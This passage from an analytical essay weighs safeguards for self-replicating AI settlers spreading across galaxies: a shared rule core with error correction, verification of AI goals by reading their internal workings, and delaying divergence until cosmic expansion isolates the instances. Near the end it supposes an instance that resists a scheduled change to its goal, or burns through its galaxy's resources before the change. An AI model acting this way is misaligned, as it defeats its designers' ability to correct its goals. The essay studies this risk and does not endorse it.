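The shared core is the set of rules that every variant must keep. It might forbid variants to land in each other's territory or attack each other's ships, and limit how much of a galaxy each may burn to launch new ships. It would also have to require each variant to build the same rules into every descendant, as Bostrom suggested for a singleton's colonizers, and to protect those rules with good error correction. Otherwise a variant could save resources by neglecting error correction and eventually drift away from the core.

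MacAskill describes a version for countries on Earth, in which two countries agree to build all their military and law-enforcement AI systems to obey a treaty. Each would need to verify the other's systems, which might become possible if people learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. The groups that designed the variants could inspect one another's work in the same way before launch. Afterwards, a variant would keep the rules because it wanted to, even though nobody could see a breach for a billion years.

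Following the rules might even help settlers compete. Hanson suggests that intense competition could favour "threads", groups of colonists and their descendants who cooperate along one path of expansion. Members avoid sending ships to the same oasis and keep outsiders away. The most successful threads gradually take over more of the frontier. Settlers who followed a good core might gain in the same way.

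Every variant still carries the core, so the core is a smaller single point of failure. Suppose a complete agent has a 5% chance of a ruinous flaw. Ten copies of it would all have the same flaw, so the chance of losing all ten is also 5%. If ten variants share only a core with a 1% chance of a ruinous flaw, and their other flaws are independent, that chance falls to about 1%.

A flaw in the core could make it too permissive or too strict. If the rules forbid landing in another variant's territory but not attacking ships on the way there, every ambitious variant can find the same loophole. If the rules require variants to treat any unexpected ship as an invader, every variant will destroy ships that come to help. A shorter core has fewer places for mistakes but may leave more loopholes.

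Variants might notice some of these flaws more easily than identical copies would notice a flaw in their shared goal. A rule that wasted a tenth of every galaxy would be bad by each variant's own standard, so all would have a reason to seek an amendment. Variants a few million light-years apart would have time to agree on one, but distant variants would not, and they might end up with incompatible rules if they made amendments separately. An amendment procedure could also let a persuasive but bad change into the core, though without one the core would keep its original mistakes.

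### Waiting until the instances are out of reach

The third safeguard is to send out identical copies and let them diverge only when they can no longer reach one another. Ord divides the future into an era of connection and an era of isolation. Isolation begins in about 150 billion years, when cosmic expansion has cut off each group of galaxies from the rest, or in about 80 billion years for ships limited to 2% of the speed of light.

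The copies would delay their divergence but not their departure. A billion-year delay in leaving would put about 20% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Later divergence could still be useful, because Ord expects that most of the computation and most of the lives in a group's history could come during the era of isolation, when trillions of years will remain before the stars go dark. A disaster in one group will then be unable to spread to another, and each group could have much more freedom to run itself as it likes.

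Some pairs of instances could diverge much earlier. Suppose two ships leave home in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, and each settles 6 billion light-years away, measured by today's distances. By the time they arrive, a signal can cover only another 10.5 billion light-years on this measure, so the ships, which are 12 billion light-years apart, can never contact each other. But instances between them could still reach both, so neighbours would have to stay alike for much longer than distant pairs.

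The safeguard depends on cosmologists being right about the expansion of space. Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements were consistent with this but didn't rule out alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, instances might never become isolated, in which case copies waiting for isolation would stay alike forever. The finite limit that makes Shulman's speed handicap negligible could also disappear.

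Waiting also leaves the copies with the same flaws for up to 150 billion years, so any flaw that ruins one galaxy in that time can ruin all the others before the first variant exists.

Scheduling a change for a later date works particularly badly when the change is to an instance's goal. An instance that knew it would have to adopt a new goal on a certain date would have the reason Omohundro describes to prevent the change. If it couldn't, it might use up its galaxy's resources before then. Changes of method don't create this conflict, because the instance can judge them by the goal it already has.

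Once the instances are out of one another's reach, none can take another's galaxies or help another. Suppose a design flaw starts to destroy habitats everywhere after 200 billion years, and one variant finds a way to repair them. It can save the galaxies in its own group, but its repair instructions will never reach the other groups.
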